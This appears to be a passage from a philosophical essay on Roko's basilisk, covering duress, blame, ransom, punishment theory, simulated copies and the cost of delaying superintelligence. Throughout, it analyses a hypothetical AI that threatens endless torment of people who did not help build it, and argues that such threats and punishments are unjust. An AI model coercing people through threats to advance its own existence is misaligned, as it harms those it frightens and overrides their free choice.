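Her first difficulty is that the rule seems to assume somebody has made a threat. Even if a court overlooked this, it would have to decide whether her belief in Bob is part of her situation. If it is, she would probably succeed, since hardly anyone who was certain of endless torment could resist. If it isn't, the court would ask how a reasonably firm person would respond to an argument on a web forum. Most people on LessWrong rejected Roko's argument, so she would probably lose. Excluding her belief seems fairer as a general rule, because otherwise people could excuse nearly anything by believing in a terrible enough punishment.

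Alice would have a harder time claiming duress in New York. The New York State Senate's *Duress* sets out a similar rule but requires the threatened force to be "imminent", which section 2.09 does not. Torment that begins a century after her death isn't imminent. The requirement also makes moral sense, because time gives people alternatives to giving in. A woman with a gun to her head can't call the police, but Alice has decades in which to argue against Bob's design or support rules that forbid it.

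Reading about the basilisk doesn't necessarily bring someone under the exception for recklessness. Under the code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who comes across the argument in a magazine hasn't disregarded any risk. Someone who has heard that the idea is dangerous and looks it up anyway is a little closer to being reckless, but the exception also requires that duress was probable, and a reader could reasonably think it wasn't.

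The exception fits better if a researcher joins a project she knows is building an AI to punish people who don't help it, and later claims that fear of the AI kept her there. She would be like someone who joins a violent gang and then says he was too afraid of the members to leave.

### Helping to build a torturer

Under the code, whether an act was the lesser of two evils is a separate question. In the earlier example, where 700,000 people refuse Bob, a helper who raises the probability that he will exist by more than 1 in 700,000 causes more expected torment than she prevents. If we ignore any effect on his policy, a small donor would probably stay far below that threshold, but a leading researcher might exceed it.

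The donor therefore has a reasonable defence. People impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive, usually for less serious reasons than avoiding torture. The researcher can't say that she chose the lesser evil, and could only plead that fear had destroyed her self-control.

Feinberg and others would be more lenient. They hold, roughly, that giving in is justified if enough is at stake for the person under pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who wanted fame or love badly enough would then also be justified in doing terrible things to get it. Another difficulty is that if Alice expects endless torment from the basilisk, she has more at stake than any finite harm, so the principle might allow her to do almost anything to anyone.

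The encyclopedia's article also points out that how we judge victims may affect whether anyone threatens them. If we excuse people who give in, more of them may do so, and whoever makes the threats gains more. By this reasoning, the researcher's colleagues should perhaps refuse to accept Bob's threat as an excuse, so that he has less to gain from frightening her. But disapproval from colleagues is unlikely to sway somebody who expects to suffer forever. A rule that kept her away from the project would probably do more good than blaming her afterwards.

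### Threats of hell

Believers in hell have lived with a similar threat for much longer. One explanation for why God does not make hell obvious is that a clear enough threat would take away morally significant freedom, the freedom to choose between right and wrong in matters that count. If everyone could see hell, they might all behave well, but only out of fear. If this is correct, perhaps nobody who is certain of Bob's threat can choose freely whether to help him.

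Many people who sincerely believe in hell still lie and cheat, so believing in a terrible punishment doesn't by itself make people unable to risk it. The risk is probably easier to take because the punishment seems distant and a little uncertain, or because they hope to repent in time. Smokers treat lung cancer in much the same way. Bob's punishment is also distant, and far less certain than cancer.

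People may still be free even when they are certain they would be punished for disobeying. Kant thought the law needs the fear of punishment because some people won't obey out of duty. Most of us are sure we would go to prison for murdering a neighbour, but we don't think the threat of prison makes us unfree. Fear more obviously takes away moral credit. A donor who gives to a hospital only because she is afraid of hell may do as much good as any other donor, but she isn't being generous.

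Hell is also supposed to punish wrongdoing, so people who fear it have a reason to behave well. Bob threatens people for refusing to help him, even though refusing may be right. If his threat did destroy freedom, it would destroy the freedom to resist him, which would further wrong the people he frightened. But it would leave him with no one to punish, because none of them would be able to refuse.

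### Whether refusing makes Alice responsible for the harm

If Alice refuses and Bob torments a copy of her, a critic might say she let this happen, since she could have prevented it by giving up some money.

The criticism relies on negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for harm they fail to prevent as for harm they cause. Consequentialists often accept something like this, because if only outcomes matter, it makes no difference whether the torment comes from Bob, Alice or a disease.

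The opposing view is that Bob is responsible for the torment, because his decision comes between Alice's refusal and the harm, and he knows what he is doing and could stop. If a man tells a woman he will burn down his neighbour's house unless she marries him, and he burns it down when she refuses, hardly anyone would hold her responsible for the fire, although she could have prevented it.

But if he had asked only for a glass of water, she should surely have given it to him. Refusing would not have made her the one who started the fire, but we might blame her for caring so little about the neighbour. So what she ought to do depends on how much he demands of her and what else her agreement would bring about, not just on who does the harm. Bob's demand seems closer to the marriage than to the water, especially if he wants help building himself.

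A helper can't use the same defence. Bob's decision also comes between her work and the torment, but she gives him the power to inflict it. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells petrol to a man who has just announced that he will burn down a house can't excuse himself by saying that somebody else lit the match. The woman who refuses to marry the man, by contrast, doesn't give him the means to start a fire.

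The defence is weaker for both of them if Bob isn't responsible for his conduct, perhaps because his programmers left him unable to care about pain. He would then be more like a landslide, and if Alice could stop a landslide from hurting someone by paying a small sum, she probably should. But paying to stop landslides doesn't make them more common, whereas Bob would threaten people only if they were likely to give in. This gives Alice a reason to refuse him even if he can't be blamed for anything.

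Refusing doesn't entitle her to do whatever she likes to Bob in return. Yudkowsky, quoted on LessWrong, suggests a rule of destroying agents that threaten to do whatever their targets most want to avoid, but never treating them the same way.

He also suggests that resistance can be proportionate. Suppose two people will share $10 only if they agree on how to divide it, and one demands $6 where $5 would be fair. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person demanding $6 can then expect slightly less than $5, and so gains nothing by being greedy. But a little more than one time in six, neither gets anything. Bob isn't entitled to any of Alice's money, so on this approach she should give him none.

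### Ransoms and later victims

Families of kidnapped people face a real version of Alice's choice. If they pay, they may save someone they love, but they also give the kidnappers money and show them that kidnapping works. Strangers whom the kidnappers take later suffer as a result.

Suppose that each ransom leads on average to *r* further kidnappings, and that every later family also pays. If *r* is less than 1, the first payment leads on average to *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r* / (1 − *r*) further kidnappings. If *r* is 0.2, the total is 0.25. If *r* is 0.5, it is 1, so the family has in effect passed its misfortune on to another family. If *r* is 0.8, it is 4.

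Few people would condemn a mother who paid even in the last case. Her child is in a cellar, and she doesn't know who the later victims will be. We might think she did something wrong and still not blame her, because no decent person could easily have refused. A government that paid might deserve more criticism, since it has a duty to protect the later victims too.

Alice has less of an excuse than the mother, because Bob has no hostage to release when she pays. She is more like someone who hears that kidnapping may become common and starts sending money to likely kidnappers, hoping they will leave her alone. Her money may also help create the threatener, whereas kidnappers exist whether or not the mother's family pays.

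In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI would probably act to cancel the effects of anything people did because of real blackmail, so that no superintelligence would gain by it. Similarly, kidnappers would have little reason to kidnap anyone if they knew that every ransom would be taken back. The suggestion assumes that the friendly AI comes first, or at least has enough power to undo what was done by people who gave in.

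### Telling other people

Someone who tells a friend about Bob isn't threatening her. On Nozick's account, a threatener decides to do harm partly to make a choice less attractive. The *Coercion* handout gives the example of an employer who says he will close his factory if the workers vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open and commits himself to closing only to influence the vote, but he is warning them if he would close anyway and wants them to know. Roko had no control over what a future agent would do, so he was giving a warning.

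Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that bluffing about harm you will do yourself is likely to be worse than deliberately giving a false warning about harm from another source, and wrong in a different way. That makes people who spread the basilisk as a prank less bad than extortionists, but not innocent, since a false warning can still terrify someone. A person who used the story to raise money for his own AI project would be closer to an extortionist, because he would profit from the fear.

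Warnings are normally a kindness because they help people avoid danger. If you tell a driver that the bridge ahead is down, she can turn round. But in Roko's scenario, Bob punishes only people who knew about him, so Roko puts people in danger by warning them.

He reported in his post that one person at the Singularity Institute had already been worried enough to have "terrible nightmares", so he had some reason to expect that he would frighten his readers even if he was wrong about the threat. He also thought that the threat might be real, which meant that, on his own view, he was exposing them to a risk of torture.

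In Roko's favour, he was criticising a design that he thought people might build. If an AI project might torment its supporters, somebody should tell its designers. But he could have written privately to Yudkowsky, who had founded the forum and whose idea of extrapolated volition Roko was criticising.

### Yudkowsky's ban

Yudkowsky said he deleted Roko's post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. He also called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters. Many outsiders concluded that he believed the argument.

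In a later account on Reddit, which LessWrong quotes, Yudkowsky said that he had been foolish to shout. It had never occurred to him that Roko was right, but he was afraid that some variant might work. He treated the post as a possible information hazard, meaning information that can harm the people who learn it. Since nobody could benefit from reading it, he thought the likelihood of harm didn't matter. He mentioned the story that the word "basilisk" comes from, in which the villains are vandals who paint a mind-erasing image on walls and decent people try to clean it off.

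Even a tiny risk would be sufficient reason not to publish if publishing had no benefit, but Roko's criticism had some, and explaining why the threat fails has more, at least for people who have already heard of it. Yudkowsky recognised this difficulty in 2014, when he gave some objections and said he was holding others back. He was reluctant to describe an obstacle to the threat in case somebody found a way round it. Such secrecy may be prudent with a dangerous pathogen, but learning that the best objections are secret will probably not reassure a frightened reader much.

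The ban seems to have made things worse for such readers. While it lasted, nobody on the forum explained what was wrong with the argument, and outside sites claimed that LessWrong's users believed it. LessWrong suggests caution in visibly suppressing a serious information hazard, because a taboo makes others curious, and says the best response is often to act as though the hazard didn't exist. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

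Yudkowsky could have removed the post quietly, written to the people who were upset, and left a short explanation for anyone who asked. This is easier to see now than it was in 2010, and he says he had no idea the affair would become so well known. He may deserve criticism for insulting Roko, but it was reasonable for a moderator to delete a post about an idea that had reportedly already given someone nightmares.

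### Readers who are frightened

Nobody seems to have measured how many people the basilisk distresses. According to LessWrong, outside sources that claimed its users were seriously worried gave no evidence beyond the moderation. It quotes one user, Gwern, who noticed that people were very confident about who was affected but didn't know anyone who was.

But some readers do suffer. In 2023, one of the forum's moderators wrote that about once a month a new user turned up worried about the basilisk or something like it. Other users would explain why there was no need to worry, and the newcomer would think of a case the explanation hadn't covered. The moderator believed that many of these newcomers were in a loop of anxiety that more argument made worse, and suggested exercise, sleep, friends and, if the worry persisted, a therapist. The moderator admitted not knowing what works, having never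 seen anyone go from very worried to not worried.

One reader replied that he had been thinking about the subject for ten months. He was grateful for the post, but one idea meant to reassure him had made things a bit more frightening. So even a careful rebuttal that is good philosophy can fail to help its reader.

A speaker's duties therefore depend on who is listening. A lecturer who discusses the basilisk with a class can reasonably expect most students to find it amusing or silly. She should probably give the objections with the argument, and she shouldn't tell the students that they are now guilty or doomed. Someone who sends it to a friend with severe anxiety has much less excuse, even if he adds a link to the objections. If a person is already frightened, the kind thing may be to talk about something else, as long as this doesn't look like another attempt to hide the truth.

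The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, whose associates became known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota wrote on a blog about coming to expect torture by "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" for continuing to try to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little.

The Zizians were in the news because the authorities had linked people in the group to violent crimes. LaSota's remark shows that one person took such threats very seriously, but not that the idea caused any of those crimes. Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, said that believing AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody is already part of the way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

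Even if a hearer committed a crime because of the basilisk, the person who told her about it would normally not be responsible for the crime. The hearer would have decided for herself what to do, just as Bob decides for himself whether to torment anyone. Fear is different because the hearer doesn't choose it. If Alice frightens a friend she knows to be anxious, Alice will find it much harder to say that the fear wasn't her doing.

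## Whether the punishment could be just

Suppose Alice did wrong by refusing to help Bob and has no excuse. Bob would still need a justification for tormenting her, because people who do wrong don't lose all protection from others.

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, sets out the two main justifications of punishment. On the retributive view, wrongdoers should suffer in proportion to what they did, whether or not this does any good. On the utilitarian view, only the future benefits of punishing can justify it. Roko's remark about injustice suggests he thought the punishment his agent would inflict was justified on the utilitarian view but not on the retributive one, though it is probably unjustified on both.

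### What a guilty person has to know

Someone deserves punishment for an act only if it was wrong, she had enough control over it, and she knew enough about what she was doing. Philosophers call the last requirement the epistemic condition. If a nurse kills a patient by injecting him with poison from a bottle that the manufacturer mislabelled, she isn't to blame. She is to blame if the label was correct and she didn't bother to read it, because she should have known it was poison.

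On some accounts, including Pereboom's, she must also have understood that what she did was wrong. Ignorance would then often be an excuse, because we can blame an ignorant person only if we can blame her for her ignorance. Perhaps she skipped a training course she knew she ought to attend, but often we can't find a moment like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Rosen for the view that we never have good enough evidence, in a particular case, to say that someone deserves blame. This lack of evidence should trouble a human judge more than Bob, if Bob really can reconstruct everything Alice knew.

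Roko's agent seems to respect the epistemic condition, because it spares people who have never heard of existential risk. But according to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko claimed that the agent would particularly target people who had thought about his argument, since they would be better at simulating its source code. That ability makes them easier to influence without making them any guiltier.

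An agent that punished people only in order to influence them would treat some of them very oddly.

| Person | Guilt, if not helping is wrong | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A millionaire who knows her money could prevent a catastrophe but has never thought about future agents | Considerable | Bob spares her, because no threat reached her |
| A reader who understands the threat but sincerely believes the machine would be a disaster | Little or none | Bob punishes him |
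| A donor who understands the threat and gives 40% of her spare income | Less than the millionaire's | Bob punishes her |
| A callous man who understands the threat but would never give in to one | Considerable | Bob may spare him, because threatening him gains nothing |

A defender of Bob might reply that ordinary law also excuses ignorant people because threats can't influence them. That may be one reason for the excuse, but the law still punishes a murderer whom no threat would have stopped, and it doesn't treat people as guiltier for being easy to frighten.

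### Endless torment for an omission

Alice's omission might have been serious. About 150,000 people die each day, or roughly 1.7 every second. If her savings would have brought a benevolent Bob into existence one second earlier, then by keeping them she allowed nearly two people to die.

Even so, she is much less guilty than someone who kills two people. Some countries make it a crime to leave a stranger to die when you could easily help, but they usually punish it with a fine or at most a few years in prison. Alice had no dying stranger in front of her. She couldn't tell whether her money would speed anything up, and millions of other people could have given the same amount.

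Whatever finite amount of suffering she deserves, endless torment will eventually exceed it, and all the suffering after that point is undeserved. Many people would add that nobody deserves torture of any length, but the objection about proportion doesn't depend on that.

Some defenders of hell reply that an offence against an infinitely great being is infinitely bad, or that the damned go on sinning and so go on deserving punishment. Bob isn't infinitely great, however powerful he may be. And once he exists, Alice can't go on refusing to help create him.

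Another reply is that Alice risked humanity's whole future, which could contain an enormous number of lives. But if Bob is there to punish her, that future probably wasn't lost, and her refusal caused at most a delay. She might deserve some blame for the risk, as does a driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody, but we don't punish that driver as if he had killed every child in the school.

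### Deterring people who have already chosen

Kaiserman points out in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* that punishing a crime can't deter that crime, because the judge already knows that it happens. Punishment can only help to prevent other crimes. When a court jails a thief, for example, other people may decide not to steal. But once Bob exists, nobody can fail to help create him any more, so punishing people for that failure can't prevent similar offences.

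Bob therefore has to defend his policy as a whole. Rawls offers a way to do this. In his example, a boy asks his father why they put J in jail, and the father answers that J robbed a bank. The boy then asks why people put other people in jail, and the father answers that they do it to protect good people from bad people. The first answer cites a past act, as a judge would, and the second cites future benefits, as a legislator would. Bob might say that he adopted his rule for its benefits, and that he now applies it to Alice because she broke it.

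Rawls was answering E. F. Carritt's objection that a utilitarian would have to hang an innocent man if this stopped a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls asks who would have the power to decide this. He imagines an institution called "telishment", whose officials may arrange the trial and condemnation of an innocent man during a wave of similar offences if they think society would benefit. Nobody could easily check the officials. People would never know whether a convict was guilty, and they would worry that they might be next. Rawls concludes that telishment would almost certainly do more harm than good.

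Bob needn't lie about what Alice did, so his policy isn't quite telishment. But it lacks nearly everything in Rawls's definition of punishment, including a trial, a recognised legal authority and a law that was in force before the offence. Rawls compares punishment to a system of prices, which can guide people only if they know what the prices are. Under telishment, the prices would change at random. Under Bob's policy, people have to work out the penalty by imagining an agent who doesn't exist yet, and he imposes it after they are dead.

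Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) raise the question of whether utilitarian reasons would definitely lead us to reject telishment. Those reasons might not if the officials were superintelligent, since Rawls's objections are largely about officials who make mistakes or abuse their power. But even if Bob never punishes the wrong person, we can still ask whether his policy does more good than harm.

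In the earlier example, Bob gained 100 from each person who helped him and lost 10 by punishing each person who didn't. A utilitarian also has to count each victim's suffering, *S*. Suppose that Bob's gain from a helper is also the good that the helper does for the world. If the threat raises the chance of help from 1% to 30%, the expected gain is 29 per person. The expected loss is 0.7 × (10 + *S*), because 70% still refuse. The policy does more good than harm only if *S* is below about 31, which is less than a third of the good that one helper does.

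If Bob punished only one refuser in a hundred but frightened people just as much, *S* could be as high as about 4,100. A brief or mild punishment might pass this test, but endless torment would not.

A utilitarian should also ask whether something less unpleasant would work as well. Kaiserman raises this problem for punishing murderers before they kill. Suppose the police could punish 50% of murderers after the crime and another 30% only before it, and could never catch the remaining 20%. If they punished the 30% in advance, a woman with her finger on the trigger could infer that she wasn't in that group, because she hadn't been punished. Her chance of punishment after the murder would then be 50 out of 70, or about 71%. But she could draw the same conclusion if the police instead sent a letter to everyone in the group and she hadn't received one. Kaiserman thinks that punishing in advance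 might still deter people before they are anywhere near committing a murder.

Bob could instead reward people who help. Alice could predict a reward as well as she could predict a punishment. If a benevolent Bob already gives everyone a wonderful life, it might be hard to offer her anything extra, but he could withhold some luxury from people who refused, which would still be a penalty but much easier to defend.

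### From the threat to the punishment

Some philosophers have tried to justify punishment by first justifying the threat of it. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, discusses one such theory by Warren Quinn, who derived the right to punish from people's right to protect themselves against crime. A householder may put up a fence to keep burglars out, and she may also threaten to punish them. If she was entitled to make the threat, perhaps she is entitled to carry it out. The two are hard to separate if she protects her house with a machine that punishes burglars automatically, because switching it on both makes the threat and arranges the punishment.

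Bob's punishment of Alice wouldn't be self-defense. He didn't exist when she refused him, so he had nothing to protect, and he had no right to her money. A man who built a machine to punish everyone who didn't send him a birthday present wouldn't be defending himself either. Bob also couldn't justify the punishment as a defense of the people who die each day, because Alice isn't attacking them.

Quinn also denied that we may punish an aggressor solely to deter others, since that would use him as a mere means. Otsuka disagrees. But Alice isn't an aggressor, so even Otsuka's more permissive view does little to justify Bob punishing her.

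Victor Tadros, whose theory Kaiserman describes, has another answer to the worry about using people. He thinks wrongdoers acquire duties to protect their victims and others from similar wrongs. It might be permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people if he would only get a bruise, but not if he would break his leg. But if he had maliciously injured one of the five the day before, he might have to put up with the broken leg. On this view, Alice might owe something to the people who died because Bob arrived late. But tormenting her does nothing for them, and nobody else will face that danger again.

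Farrell (2022), in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, makes a related argument from self-defence. If someone's wrongful conduct forces another person to choose between harming him and suffering harm, it is fair for the harm to fall on the wrongdoer. Farrell thinks this can justify some deterrent violence, though he acknowledges that warning someone doesn't obviously justify carrying out the threat. Bob faces no such choice, because nothing bad happens to him if he leaves Alice alone.

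The philosopher David Boonin objects that the self-defence theory would allow people to punish the innocent, punish disproportionately and ignore excuses. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, argues that a suitable version avoids these results. If it does, the theory has limits that would protect Alice. Otherwise, appealing to the theory doesn't show that Bob's punishment is just.

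Finkelstein and Katz (2022), in *Contrived Defenses*, ask whether someone may threaten more force than he may use, and whether a sincere threat that fails makes it permissible to use that force. Suppose a householder puts up a sign saying that he will shoot burglars. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, sets out the objection that if the burglar isn't dangerous, deadly force goes beyond what prevention would justify, and if he is dangerous, self-defence already allows it, so the sign adds nothing to the householder's right to shoot. Finkelstein suggests that rules allowing people to carry out such threats might instead be justified by their overall effects, for example if the police caught more suspects when they were allowed to shoot as well as threaten. Bob would then again have to defend his policy by its effects.

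### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, comes closest to explaining how a good agent could make a terrible threat. He imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and would be wrong. But forming the intention would probably prevent the attack, in which case nobody would die.

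We normally think it is wrong to intend to do something wrong. If I resolve to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, and he never does, I am nearly as bad as if I had killed him. Kavka thinks deterrence can be an exception, because the intention has good effects of its own and is meant to ensure that nobody has to act on it. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejects the argument that nuclear deterrence is wrong simply because it requires a wrongful intention, though he thinks there are other strong arguments against deterrence.

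Kavka restricts the exception to Special Deterrent Situations. The defender must be trying to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence. It must be likely that he needs a real intention to harm innocent people to prevent it, and very likely that the intention will work. The threatened harm must also be roughly equal to the harm of the offence, or smaller. Bob's threat fails at least two of these tests, because endless torment is far worse than a missed donation and most people who hear of the threat don't obey it. Even a threat that meets Kavka's conditions may be a bad idea. David Lewis praises this part of Kavka's account in *Devil's Bargains*, but adds that forming the intention might be wrong because it is too risky or unlikely to succeed.

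If Bob did meet all the conditions, Kavka would allow him to form the intention but would still say that carrying it out was wrong. This doesn't help Bob, because by the time he exists, the only step left is to carry it out.

The argument gives more support to Bob's designers, who live at the same time as the people they want to influence. Kavka mentions that a defender can make a threat more credible by handing it to a machine that retaliates automatically. If the designers built Bob for that purpose, they would need to show that his threat was very likely to work, because they couldn't rely on him to show mercy if it failed.

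Kavka's second paradox is a problem for Roko's assumption that the agent is benevolent. A rational and morally good agent can't form an intention to do something it knows it would have decisive moral reasons not to do. To form that intention, it would first have to corrupt itself. Kavka thinks this might sometimes be right, if it was the only way to prevent a disaster. But the agent that later punished Alice would then no longer be the benevolent one people had hoped for.

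Gauthier once argued that carrying out such threats could be rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) summarises the reasoning: if forming the intention to retaliate is the most beneficial thing you can do, the intention is rational, and if the intention is rational, so is acting on it. Gauthier later decided that this argument overlooks what you learn when a threat fails. You made the threat because you thought it was your best option, and its failure shows that it wasn't.

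Gauthier's exception for policies doesn't cover "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if carried out. That limit doesn't protect Alice, because tormenting her may do Bob very little harm. But Gauthier discusses only whether threats are rational, and he expressly leaves morality and law aside. A punishment could be rational, as a well-planned burglary can be, and still be unjust.

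### Whether guessing a rule counts as notice

Normally a law comes first, then the crime, then the punishment. In Bob's case, Alice refuses before any rule forbids it. Prepunishment, or punishing people before they commit a crime, changes the order in a different way, but the debate about it helps to show what is wrong with this change.

In Kaiserman's main example, a sheriff called Ben knows that Algy will break the speed limit tomorrow morning and that he won't be able to punish him afterwards, so he locks Algy up tonight. Algy is released in the morning and speeds. Saul Smilansky objects that Algy still has a "window of moral opportunity" in which he could decide not to speed. Christopher New replies that if we really know what Algy will do, waiting to punish him would only be an empty gesture.

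Kaiserman sides with New. He doubts that people must have done something before they can deserve anything for it. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission may deserve honours before he leaves, and if he backs out at the last minute, we may feel that he never deserved them. Kaiserman concludes that prepunishment is not wrong in principle, although we are unlikely ever to meet a case where it would be permissible.

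So an unusual order of events may not be enough to make a punishment unjust. But Algy knew the speed limit, and someone with the authority to set it had set it before he decided to break it. Rawls's definition of punishment requires the same, and he notes that Hobbes had already listed all its features. Hobbes thought that harming someone for an act that no law forbade at the time was hostility and not punishment.

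Correctly guessing a rule is different from receiving notice of it, so it isn't enough for Bob to answer that Alice had worked out his rule in advance and wasn't taken by surprise. Suppose you predict that next year's parliament will fine everyone who kept a dog this year. You may then have a prudential reason to give your dog away, but if you keep it and parliament fines you, your correct guess doesn't make the fine fair. It would be strange if fining you were fairer than fining your neighbour, who also kept a dog but paid less attention to politics.

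A published law also gives everyone the same rule, and people can check it, but Alice can only guess at the rule she faces. If a guess counts as notice, then a rival agent that punishes Bob's helpers has also given notice, and nobody could obey both rules.

Retroactive punishment sometimes seems just. After the Second World War, courts convicted people of atrocities that their own governments had permitted or ordered, and many of us think the defendants could know that mass murder was wrong without a statute against it. Bob could say that Alice likewise knew it was wrong to let people die. Whether it was wrong for her to keep her money is a separate question. But even if she knew that it was, she could have concluded from this only that she might deserve blame, not that the penalty was endless torture.

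### Punishing a copy

Alice is dead by the time Bob can punish her, so he torments a simulation of her. If a person is a particular living body, the simulation isn't Alice. There is a stronger case that it is Alice if being the same person means having the same memories, character and intentions, passed on in the right way.

But Bob could run ten simulations at once. They can't all be Alice, because they are ten different individuals who may go on to have different thoughts. Some philosophers say that identity doesn't matter much here, and that each copy inherits whatever was important about Alice, perhaps including her guilt. If so, and if Alice deserved a year in prison, Bob could create nine more years of deserved imprisonment by running nine more copies, which is hard to believe.

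If the copy is a new person, it is innocent. It remembers reading about Bob and keeping its money, but it did neither of those things. If a surgeon gave a woman false memories of robbing a bank, she might feel terribly guilty, but nobody should send her to prison. Kaiserman mentions something like the opposite case, an elderly person who, unlike the copy, did commit crimes but has no memory of them and has declined too far mentally to feel remorse. He thinks it would be repugnant to punish that person.

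Punishing the copy for what Alice did would then be vicarious punishment, like jailing a daughter for her mother's theft. Kavka gives vicarious punishment as an example of an act that absolutists think is always wrong. Even if the copy is useful to Bob as a hostage, that gives it no reason to accept its treatment as just.

Bob could instead wait for the copy to refuse him in the simulation and punish it for that. The copy would at least have made its own choice, though its refusal couldn't keep Bob from existing. If he starts tormenting it before it refuses, because he has a record of what Alice did, he is prepunishing it. Kaiserman's arguments clearly support prepunishment only when the punisher knows beyond reasonable doubt that the crime will happen, and knows that it will be impossible to punish it justifiably afterwards. Bob can wait until the copy refuses and punish it then, so his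 case doesn't clearly meet the second condition.

Bob could also prevent the refusal by never running the simulation. Kaiserman accepts that a judge can't treat a future crime as settled while he might still prevent it. Ben has a reason to let Algy speed, because stopping him would take life imprisonment or constant surveillance, which would be disproportionate. But leaving the simulation off would burden no one. If Bob runs it anyway, he is creating an offender in order to have somebody to punish.

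Bob may also lack the evidence to punish Alice justly. Kaiserman gives the example of a murder that only Alan or Beatrice could have committed. If all we know is that men committed 95% of past murders, we shouldn't convict Alan, even though he is probably guilty. Similarly, if all that survives of Alice is her username on a forum where 95% of the readers gave nothing, Bob might build a copy that refuses and feel confident that it matches her. But he would have no better grounds for condemning her than we have for condemning Alan.

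### What sceptics about desert would allow

Pereboom and other sceptics deny that anyone deserves to suffer solely because of what they did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can still accept sanctions that restrain dangerous people, reform them or deter others. They reject retributive punishment, and with it very severe penalties such as execution.

Bob has no need to restrain Alice, who is dead, and a copy inside his own program can't threaten him. Pain might make the copy regret refusing, but if the torment never ends, the copy will never have a chance to live differently. Deterrence fails because, as Kaiserman's point shows, there is nobody left to deter.

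The encyclopedia also illustrates what these sceptics deny with the example of an all-knowing judge who rewards or punishes people after their deaths, when doing so can have no further use. Only desert could make it right for the judge to treat one person worse than another. Bob is in almost the same position once he exists. A sceptic might let him ask a copy of Alice why she refused, and even try to change her mind, but would see no reason to let him hurt her.

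## Whether failing to help build advanced AI is a wrong

Even without the threat, someone could accuse Alice of doing wrong by keeping her money. A benevolent superintelligence might save a great many lives, and she could have helped to bring it about sooner. The objections to obeying threats don't address this accusation.

### The cost of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculates how many potential lives humanity loses by being slow to settle the universe. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

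Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speeding up technology, though their view might seem to favor speed above all else. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything we do is likely to change when humanity settles them by only years or decades, whereas extinction would prevent settlement altogether. On his figures, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

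He adds that standard utilitarians should put all their efforts into reducing existential risk, which is close to what Roko's agent demands. But for them, the paper supports a duty to speed up AI only if that makes humanity safer, and they could slow it down if that is safer. Bostrom says utilitarians who care mainly about people now alive would have to balance safety against speed, because those people may die of old age before they can benefit from the technology.

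In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that slowing it down at all will lead to deaths. He calls it "a form of murder" when people die because someone blocked the creation of an AI that would have saved them.

Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives that AI could end. *The techno-optimist's fallacy*, an essay on the website Slow Boring, grants that technology has done people enormous good overall, but denies that every advance must therefore be good. Chemistry and biology produced both vaccines and nerve gas, and delaying nerve gas would not have been murder.

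### Launching for the sake of people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes a more careful case for speed. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of these people die every day. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make.

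In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, so they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it would kill everyone with probability *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 more years on average, *x* must be below a third.

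This model compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept a 97% risk if they could wait for a lower one. Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people may do to each other. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would then pass the test, because the other 4% would live for 1,400 years and raise the average to 56 years. Hardly anyone would think that launch permissible, let alone that Alice had a duty to pay for it.

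### What a one-year delay costs

A simpler comparison shows how much a delay must lower the risk of extinction to save as many lives as it loses. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose that a superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths, so that launching it a year later loses 30 million lives. If the extra year of safety work lowers the risk of extinction by *d*, the delay saves an expected *d* × 8 billion lives among people now alive. This equals the number of lives lost when *d* is 30 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.375 percentage points.

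| Share of deaths the AI would prevent | Lives lost by a year's delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk, people now alive | Break-even cut, adding 100 billion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 points | 0.006 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 points | 0.028 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 points | 0.056 points |

Counting lives this way treats all deaths alike. That is reasonable if the AI would let everyone live for centuries, because an 80-year-old who died would then lose nearly as many years as a child. But if the AI would give the people it saved only ten more years each, and extinction would take 40 years from everybody, the 30 million people who died would lose 300 million years of life, compared with 320 billion for extinction. The break-even would then fall to about 0.09 percentage points.

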